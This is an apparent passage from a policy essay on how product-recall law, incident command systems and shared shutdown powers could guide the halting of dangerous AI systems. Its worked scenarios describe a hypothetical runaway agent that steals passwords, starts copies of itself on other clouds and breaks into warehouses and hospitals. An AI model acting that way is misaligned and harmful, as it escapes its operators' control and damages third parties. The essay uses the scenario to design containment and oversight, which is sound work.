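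## How does product safety law share out the duty to recall?

Product safety law gives every firm in the supply chain its own duty, whereas nuclear law and the British banking rules each make one company or person answerable for safety. If a high chair can collapse, its manufacturer, its importer and the shops that sell it must all act, whoever made the mistake.

They must often arrange a withdrawal, a recall or both. A withdrawal keeps products still in warehouses and shops from reaching consumers. A recall aims to get back products that consumers already have, though a firm may let people repair the product or throw it away themselves if that is easy and safe. The EU AI Act uses the same two terms for AI systems.

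### A high chair that collapses

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), has applied since December 2024 to most consumer products other than food and medicines. A manufacturer, importer or distributor must act once it "considers or has reason to believe" that its product is dangerous, even if the product has hurt nobody.

| Firm | What it must do about the product | Whom it must tell |
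|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Immediately correct the danger, by withdrawal or recall if appropriate | Consumers, national authorities and the other firms in the chain |
| Importer | Make sure that someone corrects the danger, and do so itself immediately if nobody has | The manufacturer and the authorities; it must also make sure consumers know |
| Distributor, such as a shop | Make sure that someone corrects the danger | The manufacturer or importer; it must also make sure the authorities know |
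| Online marketplace | Obey an authority's order about a listing within two working days, and process anyone else's safety notice within three | The authorities, about dangerous products it actually knows of; the firm whose listing it removes; buyers, if there is a recall |

Suppose a factory in Vietnam makes a high chair with a weak hinge. A company in Rotterdam imports it, a chain of Irish shops sells it, and a trader offers it on an online marketplace. A mother tells a shop in Cork that the chair collapsed under her son, who was unhurt.

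The chain must stop selling the chair, tell the importer or the factory, and make sure the Irish authorities find out. If the factory does nothing, the importer must run the recall itself. It only has to see that nobody has fixed the chairs, whereas the federal officials in Flint first had to pass judgement on a partner.

Distributors, such as shops, have a weaker duty. They must ensure that somebody corrects the danger, but the regulation does not spell out what they must do if the manufacturer and the importer both refuse. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) do state plainly that the distributor should tell the authorities if the manufacturer or importer hasn't.

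Two other rules help ensure that a recall is completed. For six years, each firm must be able to identify who supplied it with the product and which firms it supplied, so the importer can find every shop. Authorities may ask for regular progress reports and decide when the correction is complete. Perez complained that the AI Act did not require anyone to check that all two hundred employers had stopped using a faulty system.

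### Unless you know that someone has reported it

In the United States, Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires every manufacturer, distributor and retailer to report a dangerous product to a federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Importers count as manufacturers. A business must report when it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

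The law requires firms to report immediately, without waiting for an injury, and CPSC takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. A firm that is truly unsure whether its information is reportable may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the agency presumes that the firm knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found, so a firm gains nothing by not investigating.

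A firm is exempt from reporting only if it has "actual knowledge" that the agency has been adequately informed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the agency is adequately informed when its staff have received the information they ask for, as far as it is reasonably available, or have told the firm that they know enough.

An American retailer that hears about the collapsing chair can't defend a failure to report it by saying it assumed the importer had done so, even though that assumption may well be right. The retailer can ask the importer for a copy of the report. It generally can't check with CPSC, because confidentiality rules restrict what the agency may tell one firm about another's report. If the importer doesn't reply, the retailer has to report the chair itself.

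Section 15(b) gives firms a reason to act when, like the students in the seizure experiment, they don't know whether someone else already has. A firm that keeps quiet in the hope that another will report risks a penalty even if the other firm does report, unless it learns of that report in time.

This works partly because an unnecessary report does little harm. If five firms report the same chair, officials have more to read. CPSC can therefore advise firms to report "when in doubt", and it concludes that many of the reports it receives need no corrective action. Five firms that each halted a product on suspicion alone would do far more damage.

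Section 15(b) itself requires a firm to report but not to stop distributing the product. The recall usually comes afterwards, when the firm agrees to one. If it refuses, CPSC can order the manufacturer or any distributor or retailer to stop distribution, warn the public, and repair or replace the product or refund its price, but normally only after offering a hearing. The agency can go to court over an imminent hazard or to seek an urgent ban on sales.

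### The dehumidifier fires

Charley Loh and Simon Chu ran Gree USA, a Californian company that imported dehumidifiers from its Chinese manufacturer. They received a customer's video of a burning dehumidifier in July 2012, according to the indictment described in Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025). Chu had the plastic tested the next month. By September the two men had several reports that the machines could catch fire, but they kept selling them for at least six months before telling CPSC, according to CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers*. Investigators linked the dehumidifiers to more than 450 fires.

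The recall came in September 2013. In 2016 the Gree companies agreed to pay a civil penalty of $15.45 million for reporting late, and in 2021 they agreed to pay $91 million to resolve criminal charges. In November 2023 a jury convicted Loh and Chu of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the agency but acquitted them of wire fraud, as MyNewsLA notes. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38. The case was the first criminal prosecution for failure to report under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*.

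The two men kept quiet while the company went on making sales. This is a different failing from diffusion of responsibility, because they were not leaving the report to somebody else. As importers, they could not argue that reporting was the Chinese factory's job. The actual-knowledge rule could only help by making their silence easier to punish.

The punishment was also slow. Almost thirteen years passed between the video and the prison sentences, and the Act was 46 years old when prosecutors first charged anyone with this crime. Another executive might reasonably have thought the risk of prison was small, though that may be less true since 2025.

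### When does a warehouse become a distributor?

Even when the law places a duty on every firm in the supply chain, firms can dispute whether they belong to it. Amazon stores, packs and ships goods for outside sellers through its Fulfilled by Amazon programme. In July 2021 CPSC brought a case against Amazon over some of these goods: carbon monoxide detectors that didn't work properly, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules.

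Amazon replied that it was a "third-party logistics provider", a category that the Act exempts. It argued that it only held and transported the products and never owned them, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *CPSC Changes Rules for Amazon* (2025). CPSC ruled in July 2024 that Amazon was a distributor. In the ruling, quoted by Consumer Reports, CPSC cited Amazon's role in pricing, payment, customer service, returns, refunds and recalls as well as delivery. A second order followed in January 2025, and together the orders cover more than 400,000 products, according to the National Law Review.

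Amazon sued CPSC in March 2025. A year later the federal court in Maryland had not decided the case, and the two sides were discussing a settlement. The judge had given CPSC until 1 April 2026 to file its next brief, according to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026). The delay may not have left consumers in much danger, since Amazon says it had already recalled and refunded the products, but whether it did enough is one of the points in dispute.

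EU law avoids some of this argument by giving warehouses their own category. A company that provides at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, without owning the goods, is a fulfilment service provider. Its duties are usually light, but if the product has no manufacturer, importer or authorised representative in the EU, the company automatically becomes the "responsible person" and must make sure that someone corrects the danger. European authorities therefore have someone to contact even when the seller is on another continent.

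AI hosts differ in much the same way. A company that only rents out servers resembles a warehouse, while Amazon's Bedrock service is closer to Fulfilled by Amazon. A law that gave duties to "distributors" of AI without defining which hosts the term covers could lead to another five-year dispute, during which hosts would have an excuse to wait.

### How quickly and completely do recalls work?

A recall can start within weeks if the firm cooperates. CPSC's Fast Track programme is for firms ready to begin one within 20 working days of reporting the problem. If the firm contests the recall, it can take years. The agency's case against Amazon took three and a half years from complaint to final order. In the EU, national authorities have four working days to enter a measure against a seriously dangerous product in the shared alert system. The European Commission then has four more to check the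 entry and pass it on, so a warning can take more than a week to reach other countries by that route. This delay is one reason to require firms to notify the authorities in every affected country themselves.

Getting products back from homes is much harder than clearing shelves. Figures CPSC presented at a 2017 workshop suggested that firms corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those consumers already had. If 1,000 of the high chairs were in people's kitchens, the importer might expect to fix 60. The number out of use would be higher, because some people throw a recalled product away without telling anyone.

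Many owners never hear of a recall, and others ignore it. Research for the EU's reform found that about a third of consumers who saw a recall notice kept using the product. The new rules therefore require firms to contact every buyer they can identify, using data from loyalty cards and online orders. A written notice must not play down the hazard with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or mention that there have been no reported accidents.

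### Recalling a hosted model

When a developer shuts down a hosted model's servers, it stops supply and ends existing use at once. No customer has to read a notice or send anything back, so the 6% problem disappears. If the model runs on several clouds, the developer, like the high chair's importer, needs an accurate list of everyone it has supplied.

Some consumer AI already comes under the General Product Safety Regulation. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission interprets "product" to include apps and software such as chatbots, and says the regulation covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products. It also counts risks to mental health, so a chatbot whose design made users depressed could be a dangerous product. But the regulation excludes services, and it protects consumers, so it would not cover a freight company's AI agent.

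The American reporting duty would be the most useful of these rules to copy. If each customer and the cloud host in the example of the borrowed passwords had to report a suspicious login to one public body, that body would have three reports by Tuesday evening.

The exception would need to be narrower, though. Officials learn little from a second report of a high chair with the same weak hinge, but second and third reports of stolen passwords would show them that the model may be at fault. A customer should therefore be excused from reporting an incident only if it knows that someone has already reported that same incident. The public body would also have to be free to warn the developer at once, which could be difficult if legislators also copied American confidentiality rules. Ten working days to investigate is far too long when agents can break into another company in a weekend.

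Product law also deals with what customers lose in a recall. In the EU, consumers can usually choose between at least two of these remedies: repair, replacement and refund. A hospital that loses an AI system mid-shift needs a working system more than a refund. The developer could often supply a replacement by restoring an earlier version of the model, provided that version does not have the same fault.

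### Recalling copied weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer is worse placed to carry out a recall than the importer of the high chairs. It doesn't know who has the weights, and those people may also have less reason to cooperate. Parents want to get rid of a chair that might hurt their child, but a dangerous model may mostly threaten strangers, so the person who has it loses little by keeping it.

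Returning the weights would not prove that the sender no longer had them, because the sender could have kept a copy. In the Amazon case, CPSC wanted customers to show that they had destroyed the products before they got refunds. A photograph of a hairdryer with its cord cut off is decent evidence of that, but a photograph can't show that someone has deleted a file from every disk they own. A regulator also could not calculate what share of the copies a recall had reached, since nobody knows how many there are.

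Withdrawal still helps, because fewer new people will get the model. A recall notice would also reach businesses that run the model openly and have a reputation to protect. They would probably replace the model, particularly if the developer offered a corrected version, but someone who downloaded it to break into computers would ignore the notice.

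## How do emergency services settle who is in command?

American emergency services use a set of rules called the Incident Command System to decide who gives the orders. A fire crew has only minutes to settle this, and may be working beside police officers, crews from other towns and gas engineers who don't take its orders.

### Thirteen days of fires

In 1970, fires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. FIRESCOPE, the programme that grew out of those fires, records in its history *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* that all the agencies cooperated as well as they could but still had trouble communicating and coordinating. The U.S. Forest Service lists the problems at the time: supervisors had too many people reporting to them, agencies had incompatible radios and different words for the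 same things, and lines of authority were unclear. Probably the worst problem was that objectives were unclear or missing.

Congress paid for research into a better system in 1971, and local, state and federal agencies spent several years developing and testing it. It later became part of a national system for incidents of every size, from traffic accidents to major disasters. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristics*, a course by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, sets out the main rules:

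- An incident commander sets the objectives for the whole response.
- Each person reports to one supervisor, so nobody gets conflicting orders.
- A supervisor should have about five subordinates, though this is only a guideline.
- Everyone uses the same names for jobs, equipment and places.
- A commander who hands over must brief the successor, and everyone at the incident must know who is now in command.

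In the fire service, the first officer to arrive normally takes command and keeps it until somebody more senior takes over. This deals with the bystander problem, because the first officer can't assume that somebody else is in charge.

Appointing a single commander is harder when several organisations have their own legal powers. If a chemical lorry crashes on a county boundary, two fire chiefs and the state police may all have authority over part of the scene. They can form a unified command, in which their representatives agree on one set of objectives and choose one operations chief to direct the work. FEMA stresses that each agency keeps its own authority and remains accountable for it. The police still decide whether to close the road, but as part of a shared plan.

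### Who was in charge of the oil spill?

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers. Oil poured from BP's well until 15 July. According to IADC's *Unified Command*, the Coast Guard set up a regional unified command on 23 April that came to include BP, the federal government and four states.

The law seemed to settle who was in charge. Under the National Contingency Plan, the federal rules for oil spills, a federal coordinator from the Coast Guard made the final decision if members of the command disagreed. BP was part of the command because it knew its own equipment and would have to pay for the clean-up.

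*Decision-Making Within the Unified Command* (2010), a preliminary paper by staff of the Oil Commission, the national body that investigated the spill, reports that government officials at the scene all said they had been in charge from the start. But BP operated the robots at the well and controlled the ships above it, so nobody could reach the well without BP. Some Coast Guard officers said they had been more like observers of BP's first attempts to stop the leak. One recalled that BP spent five days trying to activate the failed safety valve before work on a containment dome began in earnest. In parts of the response organisation, Coast Guard staff reported to BP employees.

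BP and the public both wanted the leak stopped, but BP stood to gain from a low estimate of its size because the company's fine depended on how much oil escaped. BP's early figure of 1,000 barrels a day lasted until 28 April, when government scientists raised it to 5,000. Later government estimates were above 50,000. Scientists who wanted to measure the flow themselves needed access to the well, which BP controlled.

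The government had few experts on blowouts. As BP's efforts failed, the White House gave a larger role to a team of scientists under the energy secretary, Steven Chu. The team eventually had a veto over BP's plans for the well, though the oil-spill rules gave Chu's department no such role. Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill* reports that the team worked 15 floors away from the other federal staff at BP's Houston headquarters. An official from the agency that regulated offshore drilling spent more than two months there without dealing with the team.

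Other decisions moved outside the command. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency took over decisions about dispersants, chemicals that break up oil, although regional officials had approved their use on the surface in advance. The commission's staff found that responders and the public no longer knew who had authority over such questions. Louisiana officials were used to hurricanes, where the state leads and the federal government helps, and the governor's advisers reportedly spent days working out which law applied. BP bypassed the command and gave four states $25 million each. States and parishes spent some of BP's money on floating barriers, which left fewer for the command to place where they would do the most good.

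In its final recommendations of January 2011, the Oil Commission concluded that the federal government must be in charge of such a response. It also concluded that the government had at first lacked the expertise and capacity to oversee parts of this one, especially the effort to control the well. The staff paper did not establish whether BP's leading role made that effort less effective. According to IADC's *BP's Role*, BP's only tested way of stopping a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well, which takes months.

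The rules named a leader, but the leader could not see or reach the well without the company it was supposed to direct. A regulator that had to direct an AI developer could easily be in the same position. Senior politicians added to the confusion by taking over decisions the plan had assigned to others, as the Japanese prime minister's office did a year later at Fukushima.

### When does incident command work?

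Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), studied nine disasters to which FEMA had sent search-and-rescue teams. They found the Incident Command System useful for a range of emergency work, but only a partial solution. It worked best when the responders already belonged to a community, the work was routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements emerged. They doubted that the government could make it the basis for managing every kind of disaster.

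These are case studies, so they can't show how the same disasters would have gone without the system. But the conclusion fits the oil spill. Coast Guard officers and BP staff knew the rules, and one coordinator thought the arrangement resembled the one used in earlier spills he had handled. The trouble came from an unfamiliar kind of leak and from state officials and cabinet members who had not practised working under those rules.

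Later reviews suggest that adopting the system is easier than learning to use it. After unrest in Baltimore in April 2015, researchers at Johns Hopkins University found deficiencies in how the city trained for the system and applied it, according to Domestic Preparedness. They recommended that the police follow its basic rules on supervision and chain of command, more than a decade after the federal government had made the system a national standard. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* (2015) argues that successive revisions of the system weakened some of its management functions, including long-range planning. Planning ahead matters most in an unfamiliar incident, when responders can't rely on habit.

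AI companies fall short on most of these conditions. Developers and cloud hosts have security staff who deal with intrusions all the time, but probably few of them have practised stopping an agent together with a rival, a customer and a government agency.

### What the American plans provide

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025 after two exercises with companies and other agencies. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related security incidents and weaknesses, and what CISA may do with that information. It would help a cloud host find the right person to call, but it imposes no duty on companies and puts nobody in command of them.

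The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for officials to add AI to CISA's incident-response playbooks, which are mainly for federal agencies. A 2016 presidential directive gives more detail on who leads. In a significant cyber incident, the FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security leads the technical help for victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. The agencies can form a coordination group and bring in private companies.

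None of these documents names a lead with power to direct private firms. The federal coordinator at an oil spill has that power, and the Homeland Security Secretary would have it under H.R. 9917, the bill discussed earlier. For now, a unified command for an AI incident would depend largely on the companies' consent, unless officials found an emergency power that applied.

### A runaway agent's first six hours

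Suppose a parcel company uses an agent to maintain its computers. The agent's program runs on Cloud A and calls a model on the developer's servers. The agent finds stolen passwords, uses them to start copies of itself in other customers' accounts on Cloud A and Cloud B, and begins breaking into warehouses' computers. Suppose also that the developer and both hosts have agreed in advance to form a unified command when one of them calls for it, with a CISA officer as coordinator, although no such agreement is known to exist.

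| Time | What happens | Who joins | Whose agreement is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | A warehouse reports an attack to Cloud B, which suspends the account responsible and calls CISA | CISA and Cloud B | Nobody else's: Cloud B is suspending its own customer |
| 1 p.m. | Cloud B sees that the attacking program was calling the developer's model; the developer revokes the key it used | Developer | Nobody else's |
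| 2 p.m. | The developer traces the agent to the parcel company, which shuts down the original, but attacks continue | Parcel company and Cloud A | All members agree on objectives and an operations chief |
| 3 p.m. | The hosts find copies in nine more accounts | The nine customers, through one liaison officer | Both hosts agree on a time to cut off the copies |
| 4 p.m. | Both hosts block the copies' connections at the same moment | | Already settled |
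| 5 p.m. | The developer counts 31 copies, all stopped; the hosts count 34 | An outside evaluator | The coordinator decides which count to use |
| 6 p.m. | The hosts stop the last three copies, and a new coordinator takes over for the night | Night staff | All members agree on what must happen before anyone restarts the agent |

For the first two hours, each company halts what it controls without waiting for a plan. This departs from a FEMA rule that responders should wait to be requested, so that uninvited crews don't overburden the commander. The rule makes sense for fire engines, but a host that waited for a request before suspending an attacker's account would only give the agent more time.

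The companies need a joint plan by mid-afternoon, because if Cloud A cut off its copies first, those on Cloud B could use their stolen passwords to start replacements. The members also need to agree on what "stopped" means, so that no one announces success too early. The developer might call a copy stopped once it can no longer reach the model, while a warehouse would want to know that the copy's passwords no longer work and that none of its earlier instructions are waiting to run.

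The coordinator leads the command, but the developer is a sensible choice to provide the operations chief because it can see requests to its model from both clouds. However, the developer has an interest in reporting a small incident, as BP did in a low estimate of the leak, so someone else should count the copies. The hosts are better placed to do this. They may not want to admit how many accounts the agent got into, but the outside evaluator can check their records.

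The hardest decision comes at three o'clock, when nobody knows how many copies remain. The coordinator asks the developer to withdraw the model from every customer until the search is over. This would stop the copies that the hosts have not found, unless those copies can switch to another model, but it would also interrupt thousands of businesses unconnected to the attack. The developer refuses, as it is entitled to do in a unified command where nobody has the legal authority to settle disagreements. The coordinator can record the refusal and ask other officials to look for a legal power to compel the developer, but this may take longer than finding the copies.

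### Somebody has to raise the alarm

All of this depends on Cloud B's call at noon. If its engineer had only suspended one account, as an ordinary cloud contract allows, no one would have been in command and the other copies would have kept running. Incident command covers what people should do after an emergency has begun, but not whether an engineer with an ambiguous alert should declare one.

One designated official could declare a national emergency response to the oil spill, but the declaration still took time. Under U.S. Coast Guard instructions, the head of the service may designate a spill as one of national significance if he expects it to need extraordinary coordination. He did so on 29 April, nine days after the explosion and one day after the estimate of the leak rose to 5,000 barrels. The designation did little except allow the government to name a national commander, and the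 regional command was already at work. However, the commission's staff found that responders had been too optimistic that BP would soon control the well, and some Coast Guard officers later thought their initial response had been too slow.

An agreement between AI companies could reduce the judgement needed to raise the alarm. Any company that linked an attack to an agent running on someone else's systems would have to call the coordinator within, say, fifteen minutes, and the coordinator would have to open a command. Like an American firm's report of a dangerous product, the call would not itself halt anything, so a false alarm would do little harm. Fire brigades answer many false alarms for the same reason, and they don't expect callers to know how big the fire is.

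## Should one party decide, or should several be able to halt a system?

Requiring companies to call a coordinator brings the information to one place. It leaves open whether only the coordinator should decide whether to halt the system, or whether any company able to halt it should be free to do so.

The main argument for a single decision-maker is that it can't wait for someone else to act. If the law makes the developer decide, the developer can't assume that the cloud host will, and a hospital with a warning to report knows whom to call. A single party can also act without getting others to agree, and investigators know afterwards whose decision to examine.

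If only one party can halt an AI system, stopping it depends entirely on that party. A developer earns money from the model it would have to halt. A regulator can give in to the industry, as the US nuclear regulator did at Davis-Besse. Either can misread the evidence or have nobody on duty at night. Letting several parties halt the system means one can act when another fails to.

Different companies also hold the controls, but this is a weaker argument for having several decision-makers than it seems. One body can decide to halt a system and the companies can carry out its order, provided the law requires them to.

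### What three parties add, and what they cost

Suppose a party with sole responsibility halts a dangerous system 70% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how often companies halt AI systems when they should.

| Arrangement | Chance of failing to halt a dangerous system | Chance of halting a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides | 30% | 5% |
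| Any of three can halt it, each as ready to act as a lone party | 2.7% | 14% |
| Any of three can halt it, but each acts on only 30% of real dangers | 34% | At most 14% |
| Two of three must agree | 22% | 0.7% |
| Each of three must halt its own part | 66% | About 0.01% |

Three independent parties are far safer than one if sharing the job doesn't make each less alert. If each leaves the matter to the others, as Sagan feared guards might, three can be slightly less safe than one. With these numbers, three parties are safer than one as long as each acts on more than about a third of real dangers.

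Needless halts matter more when real dangers are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alarms are real. One party would miss 15 dangers and halt about 48 harmless systems. Three parties that could each order a halt alone would miss one or two dangers but halt about 135 harmless systems. Giving the other two parties this power is worthwhile only if a missed danger does more than about six times as much damage as a needless halt.

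Requiring two of the three parties to agree looks better in both columns than letting one party decide, but it delays a halt until a second party agrees. The parties also have to be independent. If all three rely on the developer's monitoring software and it misses a fifth of dangers, all three will miss that fifth.

The last row applies when an agent has spread across three companies' systems. Three fairly reliable companies would completely halt the agent only about a third of the time if each decided for itself. This is the strongest case for one body that can give orders to all three.

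### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why mistaken action becomes more likely as more people can act alone. Each person in their model wants the best for everyone and acts if they estimate that an initiative is beneficial. Their estimate is the true benefit plus an unbiased random error. Since anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. If the true benefit is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a lone person acts by mistake about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

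The unilateralist's curse also applies in the reverse case, where any one party can stop an initiative by withholding cooperation. For example, if a developer and its only host must both keep a model running, the more worried of the two decides whether anyone can use it.

The curse applies to halting an AI system only if each party can stop the whole service and acts on its own judgement of the common good. The retailer in the earlier example can stop only its own ordering agent, so its caution does not deprive other businesses of the model. The curse is also milder for actions that people can undo. A developer can restart a halted model, although this does not make up for the night a hospital spent without it.

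Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parties could share their evidence, each demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or let one person decide. In one version of their model, each of two people should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half a standard deviation, and each of four only if it exceeds a full standard deviation. Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the unilateralist's curse, though it would not correct that person's mistakes. A majority vote does better in their calculations because one extreme estimate cannot settle the outcome.

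These remedies would do harm if the parties were already too reluctant to act. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, and admit that history may not show a net benefit from restraining people who act alone. The critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites that admission against them. A developer that would lose revenue by halting a system, or a host that would lose its largest customer, probably needs to be pushed to halt it. The unilateralist's curse better describes officials who expect to be blamed for a disaster but not for a needless shutdown.

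A veto is easier to justify before a release than afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that before a rocket launch, every station is asked in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A needless delay usually does less harm than an explosion. Once a model is running in hospitals, a halt can hurt people too, so the most worried party should not automatically decide.

### A duty for one firm can make another do less

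Making one party responsible can also change how much the others do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a downstream firm that builds a product on the developer's AI system. The developer first pays to bring the system up to some level of safety, and the firm can then pay to raise it further. They share the product's revenue, which grows with its final safety. Each party's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive.

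Suppose the two have the same costs and split the revenue equally. In the paper's units, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the downstream firm raises it to 0.5. The developer's profit is half the revenue minus its costs:

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875

Now a regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4. This reduces the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the developer can now spend nothing and the firm must reach 0.4 by itself or leave the market. The developer's profit rises to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the firm still makes a small profit. Without the rule, the developer could not have gained by spending nothing, because the firm would have added only 0.25 whatever the developer did.

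Laufer and colleagues prove that some rule of this kind backfires whenever the two firms share the revenue and have costs of this form. For a rule to backfire, it must apply only to the downstream firm and require a level below what the firms would have reached without regulation. Suitable requirements for both firms can help. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. Each gains because the other can no longer cut back.

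The model covers spending on safety, not decisions to halt a system, and it assumes that safer products earn more. That assumption fails when an agent mainly harms people who are not customers. Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law. Still, a developer might well spend less on monitoring and shutdown tools if only its customers had a duty to halt the system. A law that names one decision-maker should therefore also require the other companies to keep their own controls working.

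### Many switches and one public order

Perez proposes a law requiring every party that controls a point where an agent can be halted to maintain the means to halt it, and to do so when ordered. To avert serious, imminent harm, the agency overseeing the system could order companies to interrupt a specified activity. The order could go to computing providers, companies that host models, and the services that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users, and set conditions for restarting. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and the companies affected could get a prompt review.

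The parties would also need a binding interruption plan before deployment. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Containing it took antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register domain names, working together voluntarily. A participant later said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

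Perez's proposal, like H.R. 9917, the bill before the U.S. Congress, would give one public body the power to order a halt, so it is less opposed to a single decision-maker than it first appears. His agency could reach cloud hosts that the bill leaves out, and could act before an incident had done its damage. But the bill names the Homeland Security Secretary, whereas Perez refers only to the agency that oversees the system. If several agencies shared oversight, each could wait for another to give the order. Companies' proposed duty to use their controls would also begin only with the order, so until then each company could still wait.

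Letting more people order a halt also gives an impostor more people to imitate. Perez would therefore have companies verify every order by a method the agent cannot interfere with. He would also delay some irreversible actions, for example by holding a money transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. Such delays give any decision-maker more time and make a hasty halt less necessary.

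### Everyone may stop, one person may restart

American offshore drilling rules already give some authority to everyone on a facility and some to one person. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, operators must give everyone on a facility the authority and responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work may resume only when the person designated as having "ultimate work authority" determines that the danger is over. Everyone must know who that person is, and if several facilities work together, one person must hold this authority over the whole operation.

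Letting any of several parties halt a system, but only one decide when to restart it, allows fast halts without arguments over restarting. Between AI companies, this suits narrow halts, such as a host blocking an agent's connections to a hospital. It suits the complete shutdown of a widely used model less well because of the unilateralist's curse, in which one party's mistaken judgment is enough to trigger the shutdown. Giving the developer the final decision on restarting is also a problem, since it earns money only when the model runs.

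### When the decision-maker does not answer

A single decision-maker can have a backup. Under a default-to-act rule, one party must decide within a set time, and another must act if the first does not. Perez describes proposals for a more drastic default, in which AI processors would stop working unless somebody periodically renewed their authorisation. That would protect against an absent decision-maker, but monthly renewals would be too slow to stop an attack in progress, and whoever controlled the renewals would become the new single decision-maker.

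| Design | Who starts the process | If the decision-maker stays silent | Who bears the cost of a mistaken halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | The Secretary | The model keeps running | The company and its customers |
| Perez's emergency order | The overseeing agency | The activity continues | The affected companies and users, until a review lifts the order |
| Offshore drilling rules | Anyone who sees an imminent danger | Work stays stopped | The companies, but not the worker who spoke up |
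| Default to act | Whoever reports the danger | The backup must act | Whoever the law chooses |
| Renewable authorisation | The calendar | The processors stop | The developer and its customers |

In the earlier example, agents in Virginia were breaking into hospitals. At 8 p.m. a hospital sends the developer, the host and a public authority the times and source addresses of the break-ins. The developer has until 9 p.m. to halt the attack or refuse with reasons. If the developer refuses or doesn't answer, the host must block connections between the host's servers and the hospital. After a refusal, the authority decides by 11 p.m. whether the agents may reconnect.

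The host could already act at 8.15, and a deadline might encourage it to wait until 9. The law should therefore let it act sooner if its own records confirm the report. The developer might also come to rely on the host, so the developer should pay a penalty for missing the deadline. At least the host would only have to check the time, rather than judge a partner's work as the officials in Flint did.

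A backup party that steps in only when the developer doesn't reply can't correct a wrong decision by the developer. Suppose the developer fails to halt 30% of real dangers, 10% because nobody replies and 20% because it wrongly refuses. A host that always stepped in when nobody replied would reduce the failures to 20%. Stopping the remaining dangers depends on the public authority, so a refusal has to be referred to someone other than the developer.

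If the deadline started only when the developer recognised the danger, the developer would gain by not looking for it. Starting the deadline with a report from outside avoids this, provided the law specifies what the report must contain. Several victims could still leave the report to one another, but sending one takes little effort. In the volunteer's dilemma with three players, the chance that nobody acts falls from 9% to 0.1% if the effort of acting falls from a fifth of the benefit to a hundredth. A victim that cannot identify the developer, as Hugging Face could not, needs the host or the authority to pass the report on.

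The deadline should stay in force until somebody has checked that the halt worked, as H.R. 9917 would require. In Virginia, the developer and host might have until midnight to show that the attack had stopped, and the hospital could check its own logs. If they couldn't, the host would have to suspend the developer's account.

### Who pays for a mistaken halt?

The host will look for reasons to doubt the hospital's report if it has to pay for every mistaken halt, but it has little reason to check the report if nobody has to pay.

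Electricity companies face a similar problem when they cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. After the 2003 North American blackout, one recommendation, listed in a U.S. Department of Energy report, was to shield operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines from liability or retaliation. A host that followed the default-to-act procedure could have the same protection, and lose it if it suspended the whole account when the rules called only for a block.

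Someone would still have to bear the loss. If the developer let the hour pass without pointing out an obvious error, it could reasonably bear its own losses and compensate its customers, which would also give it a reason to answer next time. A person who knowingly sent a false report should pay for the damage. If the authority wrongly overruled a well-reasoned refusal, compensation should come from public funds, preferably not from the authority's own budget, or its officials might hesitate for the same reason as the host.

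H.R. 9917 provides neither a liability shield nor compensation. A company that obeyed a mistaken order would lose revenue, and its customers might sue it.
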